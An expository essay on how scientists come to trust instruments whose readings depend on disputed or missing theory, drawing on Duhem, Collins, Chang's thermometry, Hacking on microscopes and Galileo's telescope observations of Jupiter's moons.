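# How to trust a new scientific instrument when its workings depend on disputed theory

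## Why an instrument's readings can depend on the theory in dispute

A scientific instrument turns some property of the world into a record that people can read. Some instruments only sharpen what people can already perceive. Others give readings of things that nobody can see, hear or touch, such as activity deep inside a working brain, so no one can check those readings by direct observation. If a reading is surprising, a critic can argue that it is an artifact of the instrument. Users then need reasons to believe the reading, and many of the usual reasons come from a theory of how the instrument works. When scientists disagree about that theory, or have none, they need other checks.

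Such disputes are common in laboratories. *One researcher's artifact is another's result*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis, describes one that the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen came across in a Princeton University laboratory for synthetic biology, the building of new things out of biological parts. Two of the scientists struggled for months to convince reviewers that their big result was real. One reviewer thought it was an artifact, a flaw that the equipment or technique had introduced into the data. The scientists could not respond by explaining the mechanism, because they did not know exactly how they had made the new thing, and part of their claim was that nobody needed to know.

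### The basic terms

In these disputes, an instrument includes the procedure that turns the raw record into a result. A brain scanner, for example, includes the software that colours its pictures.

The signal is the part of the record that the thing under study causes, and noise is irregular variation that other causes add. On a telephone line, the caller's voice is the signal and the background hiss is noise. Noise can come from almost anywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) reports that when the physiologist Bernard Katz recorded electrical activity in nerve fibres, his equipment also responded to the heavy tread of his teacher, A. V. Hill, on the stairs outside.

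Removing noise from a record takes some physics, because the remedy depends on the cause. Heat makes small currents flow in any circuit, and cooling the circuit reduces them. Shot noise occurs because light arrives in separate packets, called photons, and the number that arrives in a given time fluctuates. If a detector collects N photons on average, the fluctuation is about √N, so the ratio of signal to noise is N/√N, or √N. Cooling the detector doesn't reduce this fluctuation, but collecting a hundred times as many photons makes the ratio ten times better.

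An artefact is a feature of the record that comes from the instrument, the preparation or the analysis rather than from the object. Lens flare in a photograph taken towards the sun is a familiar example. Noise tends to average out over many repetitions, but an artefact can come back every time, which makes it much easier to mistake for a discovery. The WashU article sets out a two-part definition by Dan-Cohen and the philosopher Carl Craver. First, a stray process interferes with the causal chain between the object and the record. Second, whether the result counts as an artefact depends on what the researcher wants to know. For example, kidney stones make sparkles appear on a sonogram, an image made with sound waves. An anatomist would call the sparkles artefacts because nothing in the kidney looks like that, but a doctor would treat them as evidence of something that scatters sound in a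 distinctive way.

Calibration means finding out how an instrument responds by giving it inputs whose values are already known. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines it as a two-step operation. The first step relates the known values to what the instrument indicates, including the uncertainties in both. The second uses that relation to turn a new indication into a measurement. Suppose a bathroom scale shows 10.4 under a 10-kilogram weight and 20.8 under a 20-kilogram weight. It reads 4 per cent high, so a person who steps on it and sees 52 weighs 50 kilograms. The second step assumes that the person acts on the scale just as the weights did, which nobody doubts in the case of bathroom scales.

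The last term is theory-ladenness, the dependence of an observation, or of its interpretation, on theoretical assumptions. For example, a nurse reading a thermometer sees the height of a column of mercury. She can take it for the patient's temperature only if certain claims about mercury, heat and the human body are true, whether or not she has heard of them. The assumptions are easier to see when geologists measure the depth of a rock layer by sending sound into the ground and timing the echo. They calculate the depth by multiplying half the echo time by the speed of sound in the rock. An echo that returns after two seconds puts the layer at three kilometres if sound travels through the rock at three kilometres a second, and at four kilometres if it travels at four. Two geologists whose models of the rock give different speeds will therefore report different depths from the same echo time.

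As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the theoretical assumptions behind a reading do no harm if they are correct, and without them a scientist could learn nothing from a number in a notebook. An assumption becomes a problem when someone has a reason to doubt it.

### Duhem's point

In *Physical Theory and Experiment* (1906), the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued that physicists need theory both to adjust an instrument and to interpret what it shows. So they cannot follow the physiologist Claude Bernard's advice to set theories aside in the laboratory. A physiologist can try to, by cutting a nerve root, watching which part of the animal stops moving, and writing down what he saw. A physicist, Duhem wrote, works with two kinds of apparatus at once: the concrete one of glass and metal on the bench, and a schematic one, made of theory, on which he reasons.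 Stating an experimental result is therefore "an act of faith in a whole group of theories", and doubt about those theories can extend to the result.

Let H be the hypothesis a physicist wants to test, and let A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ be the other statements he relies on, including his beliefs about the instrument. Together, these statements imply a prediction, O. If O does not occur, at least one of them is false, but he cannot tell which by logic alone.

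Duhem's main example is Otto Wiener's test of F. E. Neumann's proposal that the vibrations in polarised light run parallel to a reference plane called the plane of polarisation. Wiener made a beam of light interfere with its own reflection from a glass plate. If Neumann was right, light and dark bands should have formed parallel to the glass. No such bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that light consists of simple periodic vibrations at right angles to the ray, that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light, and that the darkening of a photographic plate tracks that brightness. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's hypothesis by using the average potential energy to measure brightness instead, which shifted the disagreement from the nature of light to what a photographic plate responds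 to.

Duhem's reasoning about theories that fail a test also applies to instruments that give unexpected readings. The fault may lie in the theory behind the expectation, in the instrument, or in any assumption that connects the two. Hacking (1983), in the chapter *Microscopes*, summarizes this reasoning as blaming the telescope if the stars are not where the theory predicts.

How much room this leaves for argument depends on how sure people are of the other items on the list. A physicist who is 95 per cent sure of each of ten unrelated assumptions should be only about 60 per cent sure that all ten are true. Duhem held that a conclusion like Wiener's is only as good as the physicist's confidence in the assumptions behind it. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the site of an illness from its effects on the whole body. He thought a watchmaker was better placed, because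 he can take a stopped watch apart and examine the wheels one at a time.

This dependence on theory causes no trouble in most laboratory work. Duhem used the term "experiments of application" for work that relies on theories nobody present questions, such as measuring a battery's voltage in order to light a bulb. Users of a new instrument want their readings to count as routine measurements of this kind, but their critics treat every reading as a test of the instrument.

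### The experimenter's regress

One way to check an instrument is to see whether it gets the right answer. Harry Collins, a sociologist who began fieldwork among gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, argued that this check is sometimes unavailable. (Gravitational waves are faint ripples in space-time that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts.) Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, restates an argument that he first made in 1975 and later named the experimenter's regress. He argues that experiments depend on know-how that people cannot fully put into words, so the only reliable way to tell whether someone has done an experiment properly is to look at the result. Where scientists disagree about what the right result is, they cannot use this test. Feiten, in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, quotes the version of the argument in Collins's book. To learn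 whether detectable waves reach the Earth, physicists must build a good detector and look. But they will know that the detector is good only when it has produced the correct outcome, and the correct outcome depends on whether the waves are there.

### A missing theory, a disputed theory and a theory under test

These difficulties take different forms, depending on how the instrument's theory stands.

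Sometimes an instrument seems to work but no adequate theory explains why. Its users can still test it on things they know by other means, but they cannot calculate where it will go wrong. The microscope was in this position until 1873, when Ernst Abbe explained how diffraction, the bending of light around fine detail, helps form its image. Microscopists then argued over whether anyone really sees through a microscope.

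In other cases a theory exists, but competent people reject part of it, often the claim that the instrument behaves with the new object as it does with familiar ones. Galileo's telescope is an example in one respect, since he had to assume that the laws of vision are the same in the heavens as on Earth, and a critic could reject that assumption. Another example is Joseph Weber's gravitational-wave detectors, which were large aluminium bars meant to vibrate when a wave passed. Collins (1985) observes in *Changing Order* that one could dispute whether the force physicists used to calibrate such bars mimics a gravitational wave.

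The disputed theory behind an instrument need not be the theory its readings are used to test. An astronomer, for example, can use optics to test a claim about planets. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Observation* (1998) uses this distinction to avoid the circularity of testing a theory with observations that assume it. Every observation depends on theory, but that theory may be different from the one being tested. This is generally called independence, and it comes in degrees. Two checks are independent to the extent that a single error could not make both wrong.

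That separation disappears when the instrument relies on the very theory it is supposed to test. Physicists have still learned from such experiments. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley sent light along two arms at right angles and rotated the apparatus, expecting the Earth's motion through the aether, the medium then thought to carry light, to shift a pattern of bright and dark fringes. They assumed the aether existed when they calculated how large the shift should be. They did not see the expected shift, and physicists eventually took its absence as evidence against the aether. Robert Millikan, who measured the charge on drops of oil, likewise assumed that electric charge comes in equal units, but his apparatus could have given him charges of any size. In both cases the theory shaped the experiment without determining the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that relying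 on the theory under test is a serious fault when it guarantees a favourable result, and that whether it does so has to be checked case by case.

An AI-designed instrument could fall under any of these headings. People may have no explanation of why it works, may disagree about the explanation, or may be using it to test a theory that the AI itself proposed.

### The order of the checks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) lists several strategies that experimenters use to defend a result, and warns that no single strategy or fixed combination guarantees a correct result. The strategies can still be put in a sensible order, because some are hard to interpret until others are done.

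The investigator first lists each step between the object and the final result, along with the assumption each step needs, and marks the assumptions that a critic rejects or that belong to the theory under test. Without this list, nobody can tell which doubt a later check removes, or whether two checks share an assumption and could fail together.

An investigator can test a new instrument on known objects. Someone with a new kind of spectrometer, which separates light into its wavelengths, can point it at hydrogen, whose visible light falls in a well-known set of lines called the Balmer series. If the lines are missing, the investigator has good reason to distrust everything else the device shows. This check requires very little theory, so it can be done even when nobody knows how the instrument works. But passing it doesn't show that the instrument works as well on objects unlike those tested.

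The next step is to look for artefacts, including those that should be there. Chemists recording the infrared spectra of organic molecules sometimes had to mix the sample into an oil paste. The oil's spectrum should then have appeared on top of the sample's, and when it did, the chemists had more reason to trust the rest of the record.

When investigators cannot produce the real signal on demand, they test the instrument with a surrogate signal, a known input that stands in for the real one, to find the weakest input the instrument can register. Without that figure, a blank record means little, because an instrument too insensitive to detect the signal would produce the same blank.

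Measuring false alarms deals with the opposite error. The false-alarm rate is how often noise alone would produce an event at least as striking as the one observed. In the 1960s particle physicists looked for new particles as bumps on a graph, and informally accepted a bump that stood three standard deviations above the background. Chance produces a bump that large in 0.27 per cent of the intervals on such a graph, so a thousand intervals would yield two or three false bumps. After someone pointed out how many graphs the field plotted each year, physicists raised the threshold to four standard deviations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the probability of a chance bump that large as 0.0064 per cent.

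The last step is to hide the answer from the analysts, because by then people are the most likely remaining source of error. Millikan's apparatus did not fix the answer in advance, but he could still choose which data to publish. In April 1912 he wrote "Publish" beside the data for one oil drop, calculated a charge that did not fit his other results, and wrote "Won't work" instead. He never published the drop or his reason for leaving it out. Analysts who do not know which answer is wanted cannot select data to favour it. James Chadwick applied this principle in a dispute between his colleague Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson. Pettersson's assistants watched a screen for the faint flashes that charged particles make, and they reported flashes with elements for which Rutherford's observers saw none. Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and had the assistants watch as usual. Without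 telling them, he alternated between the normal setup and one in which no particles could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both, and the two laboratories agreed to discard the data.

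## Working out which theories a reading relies on

An investigator can arrange her list of steps and assumptions as a chain, from the object and its interaction with the instrument, through the device, the record and the analysis, to the claim someone wants to make. Each link may rest on a theory or only on practical experience. She then marks the links that use the theory under test.

Reading a car's petrol gauge takes a short chain of inference. As Nola (1986) points out in *Observation and Growth in Scientific Knowledge*, a driver does not see inside the tank. He sees the needle at zero and concludes that the tank is empty. His conclusion is sound only if this conditional statement is true: in conditions C, if the gauge reads zero, the tank is empty. The conditions include a working float, a charged battery and an ignition that is switched on. The driver need not know these conditions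 or any physics, but if someone doubts the statement, someone else has to establish it from everyday experience with gauges or from physics.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the method behind coloured pictures of the working brain, has a much longer chain. This is how it looks when set out from the description in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

| Link | What happens | What supports it |
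|---|---|---|
| Object | Nerve cells fire during a mental task, and the blood just downstream carries more oxygen | Physiology of blood flow in the brain |
| Interaction | Magnetic pulses make protons in the body give off radio signals, which fade at a different rate where the blood is rich in oxygen | Physics of protons in magnetic fields |
| Device | The scanner picks up the signals | Electronics |
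| Record | A computer stores them as numbers | Electronics |
| Analysis | Algorithms estimate where each signal came from, how much oxygen the blood held there, and how active the nearby nerve cells were | Statistics, and the physiology of blood flow again |
| Claim | The coloured region does some of the work of the task | Psychology, which guides the choice of tasks to compare |

The same chain needs different marks for different questions. A psychologist testing a theory of memory would look for that theory in the last row, where it may have influenced her choice of tasks. A physiologist who wants to know whether blood oxygen follows the firing of nerve cells has a bigger problem, because the analysis assumes that it does. He cannot use the finished picture to measure firing, so he needs another method, such as recording with an electrode.

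Calibration needs a separate chain from measurement because the object and the instrument change. *Terminal obsession* describes a physicist reading an electric meter. The pointer acts as an extension of the physicist while he measures a current, which is the object. When he calibrates the meter, the pointer becomes part of the object, and the light he sees it by becomes the instrument.

### Kosso's independence

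The philosopher Peter Kosso, who wrote the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on observation, calls an observation independent when the theories it relies on do not include the theory it tests.

Suppose an archaeologist believes that migrants carried a style of pottery from east to west, and she wants to know whether the eastern sites are older. If she dates the sites by the radioactive carbon in charred seeds, she relies on nuclear physics, and the carbon decays at the same rate whether or not the migration happened. If she dates them by their pots, assuming that the style began in the east and spread west, the eastern sites will come out older even if the migration never happened.

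An investigator can look for dependence in a chain by supposing that the tested theory is false and asking which links she would then have to give up. The archaeologist would have to give up her pottery dates but not her carbon dates. But independence doesn't make a supporting theory true. If physicists had the decay rate of carbon wrong, all her carbon dates would be wrong too, though not because she had assumed the theory she was testing.

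### A voltmeter that assumes Ohm's law

Kosso's independence is sufficient to break a circle, but it isn't necessary. An example is a test of Ohm's law with an ordinary moving-coil voltmeter. According to the law, the current I through a conductor is proportional to the voltage V across it, so V = IR, where the resistance R is constant.

The voltmeter contains a coil between the poles of a magnet. Current makes the coil turn against a spring, and a needle shows how far it has turned. So the meter responds to current, and its maker needs Ohm's law to mark the dial in volts. Suppose that the coil and a resistor in series with it have a total resistance of 10 kilohms, and that a current of 1 milliampere moves the needle to the end of the scale. Since 0.001 A × 10,000 Ω = 10 V, the maker prints "10 V" there.

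A student connects this meter across a filament lamp, measures the current through the lamp with a second meter, and plots current against voltage. If the lamp obeys Ohm's law, the points will lie on a straight line, so a lamp that takes 100 milliamperes at 1 volt should take 1,000 at 10 volts. A filament lamp might take only about 350, because a hot filament resists current more than a cold one, and the points would then lie on a curve. The maker used Ohm's law to mark the dial but applied it only to the meter's resistor, so the student can still use the meter to discover that the lamp doesn't obey the law.

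A circle is harmless as long as the test can come out against the theory. The student could easily fail to meet this condition by testing the law on the meter's own resistor. The dial reading divided by the current would then always be 10,000 ohms, because the maker calculated the dial's scale that way.

A shared fault can have the same effect, and is harder to notice. Imagine that all resistors of a certain make depart from Ohm's law in the same way, so that the current at voltage V is g(V)/R, where g is an unknown curve. The meter uses one of these resistors, and the student tests another. The current through the meter is g(V)/10,000, and the dial shows 10,000 times that, which is g(V). The current through the test resistor is g(V)/R. When she plots this current against the dial reading, she gets a straight line whatever the curve g is, and concludes that the law holds.

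The lamp's bent line shows that the lamp and the meter's resistor cannot both obey Ohm's law, but in principle the resistor could be the one that doesn't. She has some reason to think it is the lamp, because at 10 volts the lamp gives off 3.5 watts, enough to make it glow, while the meter gives off a hundredth of a watt and hardly warms up. She could settle the matter with an electrostatic voltmeter, which measures the attraction between charged plates and doesn't need Ohm's law. Physicists who accept the result can keep a narrower law, which holds for a metal at constant temperature.

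In *Circularity*, the philosopher John Norton treats finding a circle as the start of an inquiry. Some circles leave the content of a claim open, so that people can at best settle it by convention, while others fix the content uniquely and without contradiction. Simple algebra has examples of both. The equation x = x is true of every number, so it does not determine x. The equation x = 1 + x/2 also has x on both sides, but only 2 satisfies it.

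An investigator can sometimes find out whether an assumption matters by repeating the calculation with the opposite assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an example that the philosopher Ronald Laymon drew from the Michelson–Morley experiment. After Michelson failed to find the effect of the aether, the aether's defenders proposed that the arms of his apparatus shrank as they moved through it. Morley and Dayton Miller set out to test this idea, yet they assumed no shrinkage when they determined the length of the arms. Laymon argues that assuming shrinkage would have given the same expected shift in the fringes, apart from negligible terms.

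Doboszewski and Elder (2025), as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, list five ways to reduce the risk when a theory has gone into the data. Their main examples come from black hole astronomy, but the student with the lamp could use all five. She could get independent evidence from the electrostatic voltmeter. She could weaken her assumption by letting the meter's resistance vary by 1 per cent and widening her error bars to match. She could compare the data with a specific rival law, such as one in which current grows with the square root of voltage. She could look for an effect that many rival laws would produce, which here would be any bend in the graph of voltage against current. Or she could add a parameter by fitting V = IR + kI³ and checking whether k differs from zero.

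### Thermometers and the problem of nomic measurement

The student could turn to another kind of voltmeter, but early makers of thermometers had no instrument that everyone already trusted. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, calls their difficulty the problem of nomic (law-dependent) measurement. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book of that name, gives the problem in four steps. Someone wants to measure a quantity X, here temperature. They cannot observe X directly, so they infer it from something observable, Y, such as the length of a mercury column. This requires a law connecting the two, X = f(Y). But to find f by experiment, they would have to know X and Y at the same time, and the thermometer was meant to supply X.

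Thermometer makers marked 0 where water freezes and 100 where it boils, and divided the space between evenly. This assumes that the liquid expands evenly as it warms, which cannot be true of every liquid. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water all agree at 0 and 100, because their makers set them there, but when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

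Jean-André De Luc tried to find the true temperature scale in 1772 by mixing hot and cold water. He expected equal amounts at freezing and boiling point to give a mixture halfway between. On his scale water boiled at 80, so the mixture should have been at 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol thermometer 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2. De Luc concluded that nature had provided mercury for making thermometers. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, and nobody could check that without a thermometer they already trusted. John Dalton's theory of caloric, the substance that many then took heat to be, implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy's rival theory implied that they were cooler.

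Pierre-Simon Laplace used caloric theory to argue for the air thermometer. He took the pressure P of a gas to be proportional to ρ²c², where ρ is its density and c the free caloric in each molecule, and its temperature T to be proportional to ρc². It follows that P is proportional to ρT. Density is inversely proportional to volume, so at constant pressure the volume of the gas is proportional to its temperature, and an air thermometer gives the true scale. Physicists later gave up caloric theory, so this argument no longer supports the air thermometer.

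Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, set a more modest test. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) explains that he checked whether thermometers of one kind still agreed when he changed the details of their construction. Chang calls this comparability. Regnault varied the glass in his mercury thermometers, because the reading depends on the expansion of both the mercury and the glass, and different glasses expand differently. When his air thermometer read 250 °C, the mercury thermometers read 250.05 in ordinary glass, 251.44 in Swedish glass, 251.85 in green glass and 253.00 in crystal. At 350 °C, ordinary glass gave 354.00 and crystal 360.50.

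He varied the density of the air by filling one air thermometer at a pressure of about 763 millimetres of mercury and another at about 583, then heated them together. Both read 95.57 °C at first, then 212.25 and 212.27, and at the top of the range 339.68 and 339.39. They never differed by more than 0.3 degrees. Air expands about twenty times as much as mercury for the same rise in temperature, so the behaviour of the glass matters far less than in a mercury thermometer.

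Regnault's air thermometer contained a mercury thermometer, which he used to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes, even though his own results counted against mercury. According to NYU's notes, Chang calls this legitimate because the tubes held so little air that an error there would hardly change the final reading, and because mercury and air thermometers nearly agreed at the tubes' moderate temperatures. Regnault was also comparing final readings, which could have disagreed if the mercury had spoiled them.

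His test relies on the principle that a real property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. Chang calls this the principle of single value. If two mercury thermometers read 354.00 and 360.50 in the same bath, at least one of them is wrong, and anyone who buys a mercury thermometer without knowing which glass it is made of may have the wrong one. So a kind of thermometer has to pass the test before people can trust it to give true temperatures.

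Thermometers of one kind can pass this test and still have a false scale. If someone replaced each mark t on a hundred perfect thermometers with t²/100, the marks at 0 and 100 would stay the same, but 50 would become 25. The thermometers would still agree with one another, and all would be wrong by up to 25 degrees. Regnault's figures could not rule out a milder distortion of this sort in air. Agreement within each kind also would not decide between two gases. In one of his comparisons, an air thermometer read 320.68 °C when one filled with sulphur dioxide read 317.73 °C. If every sulphur dioxide thermometer had agreed with every other, both gases would have passed, with different scales. According to NYU's notes on measuring high temperatures, Regnault had also not shown that air expands evenly, and his tests stopped at about 340 °C.

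How closely thermometers appear to agree also depends on the precision of the measurements. Regnault found that air, hydrogen and carbon dioxide thermometers agreed to within about 0.2 degrees, which he took to be within his experimental error. According to *Standard Scale of Temperatures*, a chapter from an old textbook on measuring high temperatures, Pierre Chappuis later found small systematic differences between gases. His nitrogen and hydrogen thermometers differed by about a hundredth of a degree between 0 and 100 °C.

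Better evidence that the air scale was true came from a different theory. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work, to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* records that experiments by Thomson and James Joule then showed that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with this scale for practical purposes. This agreement was stronger evidence than another match between air thermometers, because Thomson had not assumed that air expands evenly.

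### Whether users need the theory

Regnault judged his thermometers with very little theory of heat. Ian Hacking similarly claims in *Microscopes* that people need theory to make a microscope but not to use one. An interference-contrast microscope, for example, puts lopsided fringes around objects. Optics explains the fringes, but a biologist can learn from practice to ignore them, and Hacking thinks few biologists know enough optics to satisfy a physicist. He holds that even in making microscopes, theory played only a modest part and engineering counted for more. In 1910, decades after Abbe had explained how a microscope works, English makers who worked mainly from experience were still making microscopes as good as Zeiss's or better.

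His most striking case is the field-emission microscope. In it, a strong electric field pulls electrons from a fine metal tip towards a screen, where they form a greatly enlarged picture. Scientists used it to picture ring-shaped molecules, and treated the pictures as confirming August Kekulé's 1865 proposal that benzene is a ring of six carbon atoms. At first they thought the pictures showed something like shadows of the molecules. Later they decided that the pictures came from diffraction, but they went on trusting them. Hacking concludes that their confidence cannot have come from theory.

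Hacking heard this story from the philosopher Heinz Post in a letter, and gives no published source. If the story is true, people kept their belief when the theory changed, though they may not have been justified in doing so. A ring in a shadow is good evidence of a ring-shaped object, but a small solid disc can also produce rings by diffraction. Someone who moves from the shadow theory to the diffraction theory therefore needs a new reason to think the molecule is a ring. The scientists may have had one, from chemistry or from other instruments, but the picture alone would not be enough.

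In *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy* (1982), Dudley Shapere gave theory a much larger part in observation. On his account, which Nola quotes, people directly observe an object if a suitable receptor receives information from it without interference. Current science determines what counts as information, a suitable receptor and interference, and therefore what counts as observation.

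Shapere's example is the centre of the Sun. Light from there scatters so often that it takes many thousands of years to reach the surface, and by then it has lost nearly all trace of where it began. Neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter, fly straight out and reach the Earth in about eight minutes. Physicists therefore talked of observing the Sun's centre with an underground tank of cleaning fluid that caught a few of them. To interpret the tank this way, they needed a theory of the source to know what the Sun emits, a theory of transmission to know that neutrinos get out, and a theory of the receptor to know what a captured neutrino leaves behind.

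Part of the theory of transmission was wrong. The tank caught about a third of the neutrinos that physicists expected, and for some thirty years they disagreed about whether the detector, the model of the Sun or the theory of neutrinos was at fault. Neutrinos in fact change type on the way to the Earth, and the tank could catch only one type.

Linden (1992), in *Shapere on Observation*, objects that Shapere's definition is all or nothing while his examples are matters of probability. Light from the Sun's centre is very likely to change on the way out and a neutrino is not, but the definition's phrase "without interference" doesn't allow for degrees. Linden argues that only the amount of alteration could plausibly support the definition, and that even a version based on it doesn't give a sufficient condition for observing something. This is a problem for Shapere's definition of "observe",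 but it doesn't remove the need for a theory of neutrinos.

Hacking is right about users who can check a link for themselves, because they can rely on experience instead of theory. A microscopist can prod a specimen with a needle and watch it move, and a driver who doubts the petrol gauge can put a dipstick in the tank. Physicists couldn't directly check the links between the Sun and their neutrino detector, so they had to support them with theory, and a mistake about neutrinos changed what the detector seemed to show about the Sun.

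## Testing the instrument on known objects: Galileo's telescope

In 1609 people could easily check what a telescope showed of a distant church by walking to the church. They had no such check when Galileo Galilei announced in March 1610 that four moons circled Jupiter, so astronomers and philosophers had to decide whether an instrument that worked for objects on Earth would also work for objects in the sky.

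### The telescope and its tests on Earth

In 1609 Galileo, then a professor of mathematics at Padua in the Republic of Venice, heard that a Dutchman had made a device for seeing distant things as if they were near, and he set out to build one. *The Sidereal Messenger*, the short book in which he announced Jupiter's moons, describes a lead tube with a lens at each end. Both lenses were flat on one side. On the other side, the front lens bulged outwards and the lens next to the eye curved inwards. His first telescope made things look three times as wide, and a later one about eight times. He wrote that his best made them look nearly a thousand times larger, but he was counting area, so it magnified their width about thirty times. Linda Hall Library's *Galileo Galilei* (2022) gives a magnification of twenty for the telescope he turned on Jupiter.

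The front lens bends the light from a distant point so that the rays would meet behind it. Before they meet, they reach the eyepiece, which makes them parallel again so that the eye can focus them. The magnification equals the focal length of the front lens divided by that of the eyepiece. Longhin (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of Galilei's observations of Jupiter satellites*, describes a replica with focal lengths of 1,000 and 50 millimetres, which magnifies 1,000/50 = 20 times. In January 1610 Jupiter was about 45 arcseconds wide (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Magnified 20 times, it would have looked about 900 arcseconds wide, about half the width of the full Moon to the naked eye.

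People could measure a telescope's magnification without knowing how it worked. Galileo told his readers to fix two paper squares to a wall, one with sides twenty times as long as the other's. They were then to look at the small square through the telescope with one eye and at the large square with the other eye unaided. If the squares looked the same size, the telescope magnified twenty times.

The tests on buildings and ships went well. Museo Galileo's *Astronomical discoveries and return to Florence (1609-1610)* quotes the Venetian senator Antonio Priuli, who used the telescope to see the church of Santa Giustina in Padua and watch people going in and out of a church on the island of Murano. Galileo wrote that elderly senators climbed the bell towers of Venice to look for ships, and saw them through the telescope two hours before anyone could see them without it. The ships were a particularly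 good test because they then sailed into the harbour, where people could check what they had seen.

At a demonstration in Rome in April 1611, guests counted the windows of a palace sixteen miles away. At two miles they read an inscription, including the points carved between the letters. In *Against Method*, the philosopher of science Paul Feyerabend quotes this account from a professor who was there. He also quotes a Roman newsletter, which reported that some guests observed the sky until one in the morning and still could not agree.

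### The observations of January 1610

On 7 January 1610 Galileo saw three small stars close to Jupiter, two to the east and one to the west. They lay in a straight line, but he took them for ordinary stars far beyond the planet. The next night all three were to the west. He supposed that Jupiter had moved east past them, although according to his tables it should have been moving west. After a cloudy night he found only two stars, both to the east, which would mean that Jupiter had reversed direction. On 11 January the two were farther out, and one now looked much larger than the other. He concluded that the stars themselves were moving. Two nights later, with the telescope on a firmer mount, he saw a fourth.

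Galileo kept observing until 2 March and published eleven days later. The book includes more than sixty positions of the moons, which take up about 40 per cent of the text. Mario Biagioli argues in *Replication or Monopoly?* that Galileo's case rested on these repetitive pages. Someone who looked at Jupiter for only a few minutes would see a few bright dots and could reasonably blame the lenses for them. But a flaw in a lens would hardly produce dots that moved from night to night along the same line and stayed with Jupiter as it crossed the sky.

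### The Bologna demonstration

On 24 and 25 April Galileo showed his telescope at the house of the astronomer Giovanni Antonio Magini in Bologna. Magini wrote to Johannes Kepler, the imperial mathematician in Prague, that more than twenty learned men had come and none had clearly seen the new planets.

The telescope was very hard to use. Longhin found that his replica showed a patch of sky about half as wide as the full Moon. Finding Jupiter could take minutes. The Earth's rotation then carried the planet from the centre of the view to the edge in less than a minute, and an observer could lose it sooner by touching the tube with his eye. Galileo warned that the observer's pulse and breathing shook the instrument. Guests using it for the first time could easily have missed four faint dots.

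Magini's Bohemian assistant, Martin Horky, secretly made a cast of the telescope's front lens during the visit. He thought the telescope was at fault, and wrote to Kepler that it worked wonderfully on earthly things but deceived people in the heavens, where some fixed stars appeared double. He then published a pamphlet accusing Galileo of inventing the moons for money. According to Museo Galileo's *Martin Horky*, Magini also suspected an optical illusion, but he threw Horky out of his house when he learned of the pamphlet, and Kepler ended his friendship with Horky.

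Horky had looked through the telescope, but Cesare Cremonini, a philosopher at Padua and a friend of Galileo's, refused, saying that looking through the lenses would confuse him. Gray, in *Galileo and the telescope*, says that some of the guests at Bologna also refused. Magini looked and saw no moons, which Biagioli attributes to poor eyesight, but by June Magini had endorsed another observer's sighting.

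Other people saw the dots but would not call them moons. In an August letter to Kepler, reproduced by Famous Trials, Galileo complained that many people in Pisa, Florence, Bologna, Venice and Padua had seen them but remained undecided. One man in Venice had observed them several times and still denied that they were planets.

The failures at Bologna were evidence that beginners could not rely on the telescope, and Horky's report of seeing single stars doubled was evidence that it could produce false images. Cremonini's refusal to look through it was not evidence about how well it worked.

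### The case against the telescope

Early telescopes put coloured fringes around bright objects, blurred anything near the edge of the view, and could produce double images. Someone looking at a church can allow for these faults because he knows that it has no purple outline and that there is only one church. He can't do the same for a dot that nobody has seen before, because he doesn't know what it should look like.

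Galileo admitted that a telescope magnifying other objects a hundred times made stars look barely four or five times larger. He explained that bright stars look too big to the naked eye because it surrounds them with false rays, which the telescope removes. He was broadly right, since the stars are far too distant for their true width to show. But a critic could reply that ships were a poor test of an instrument that magnified ships and stars by different amounts.

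Galileo had no adequate theory to answer with. He claimed to have built the telescope through deep study of refraction, the bending of light as it passes into glass, and promised to explain the theory in another book, which he never published. Feyerabend thinks Galileo worked mainly by trial and error. In October 1610, more than six months after announcing the moons, Galileo was still asking for a copy of Kepler's 1604 book on optics.

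The Aristotelian philosophers who dominated the universities had a further objection, based on their view that the heavens consist of a fifth element, unlike the earth, water, air and fire found below the Moon. The tests on churches and ships supported a conditional like the one for the petrol gauge: in conditions C, if the telescope shows an object, the object is there. But those tests took place on Earth, on large and familiar objects, so an Aristotelian could accept the results and still deny that C holds when the telescope is pointed at the sky. Galileo could not simply assume that it does, because the difference between the Earth and the heavens was part of the dispute.

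### Feyerabend's version and the replies

Feyerabend used this case to attack the idea that science advances by following rules of method. He grants that the telescope worked on Earth, but calls its use on the stars "an entirely different matter". In his view, Galileo could not justify that use, and relied partly on the match between his telescopic observations and Copernicus's claim that the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun.

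If Copernicus's theory was right, Mars should look about sixty times as large at its nearest as at its farthest, but to the naked eye it looks only four or five times as large. Venus should vary by a factor of nearly forty, but people could barely see it vary. The telescope removed the discrepancy. Feyerabend argues that the theory and the telescope were each used to support the other, even though the theory conflicted with the evidence and nobody had reason to trust the telescope for observing the sky.

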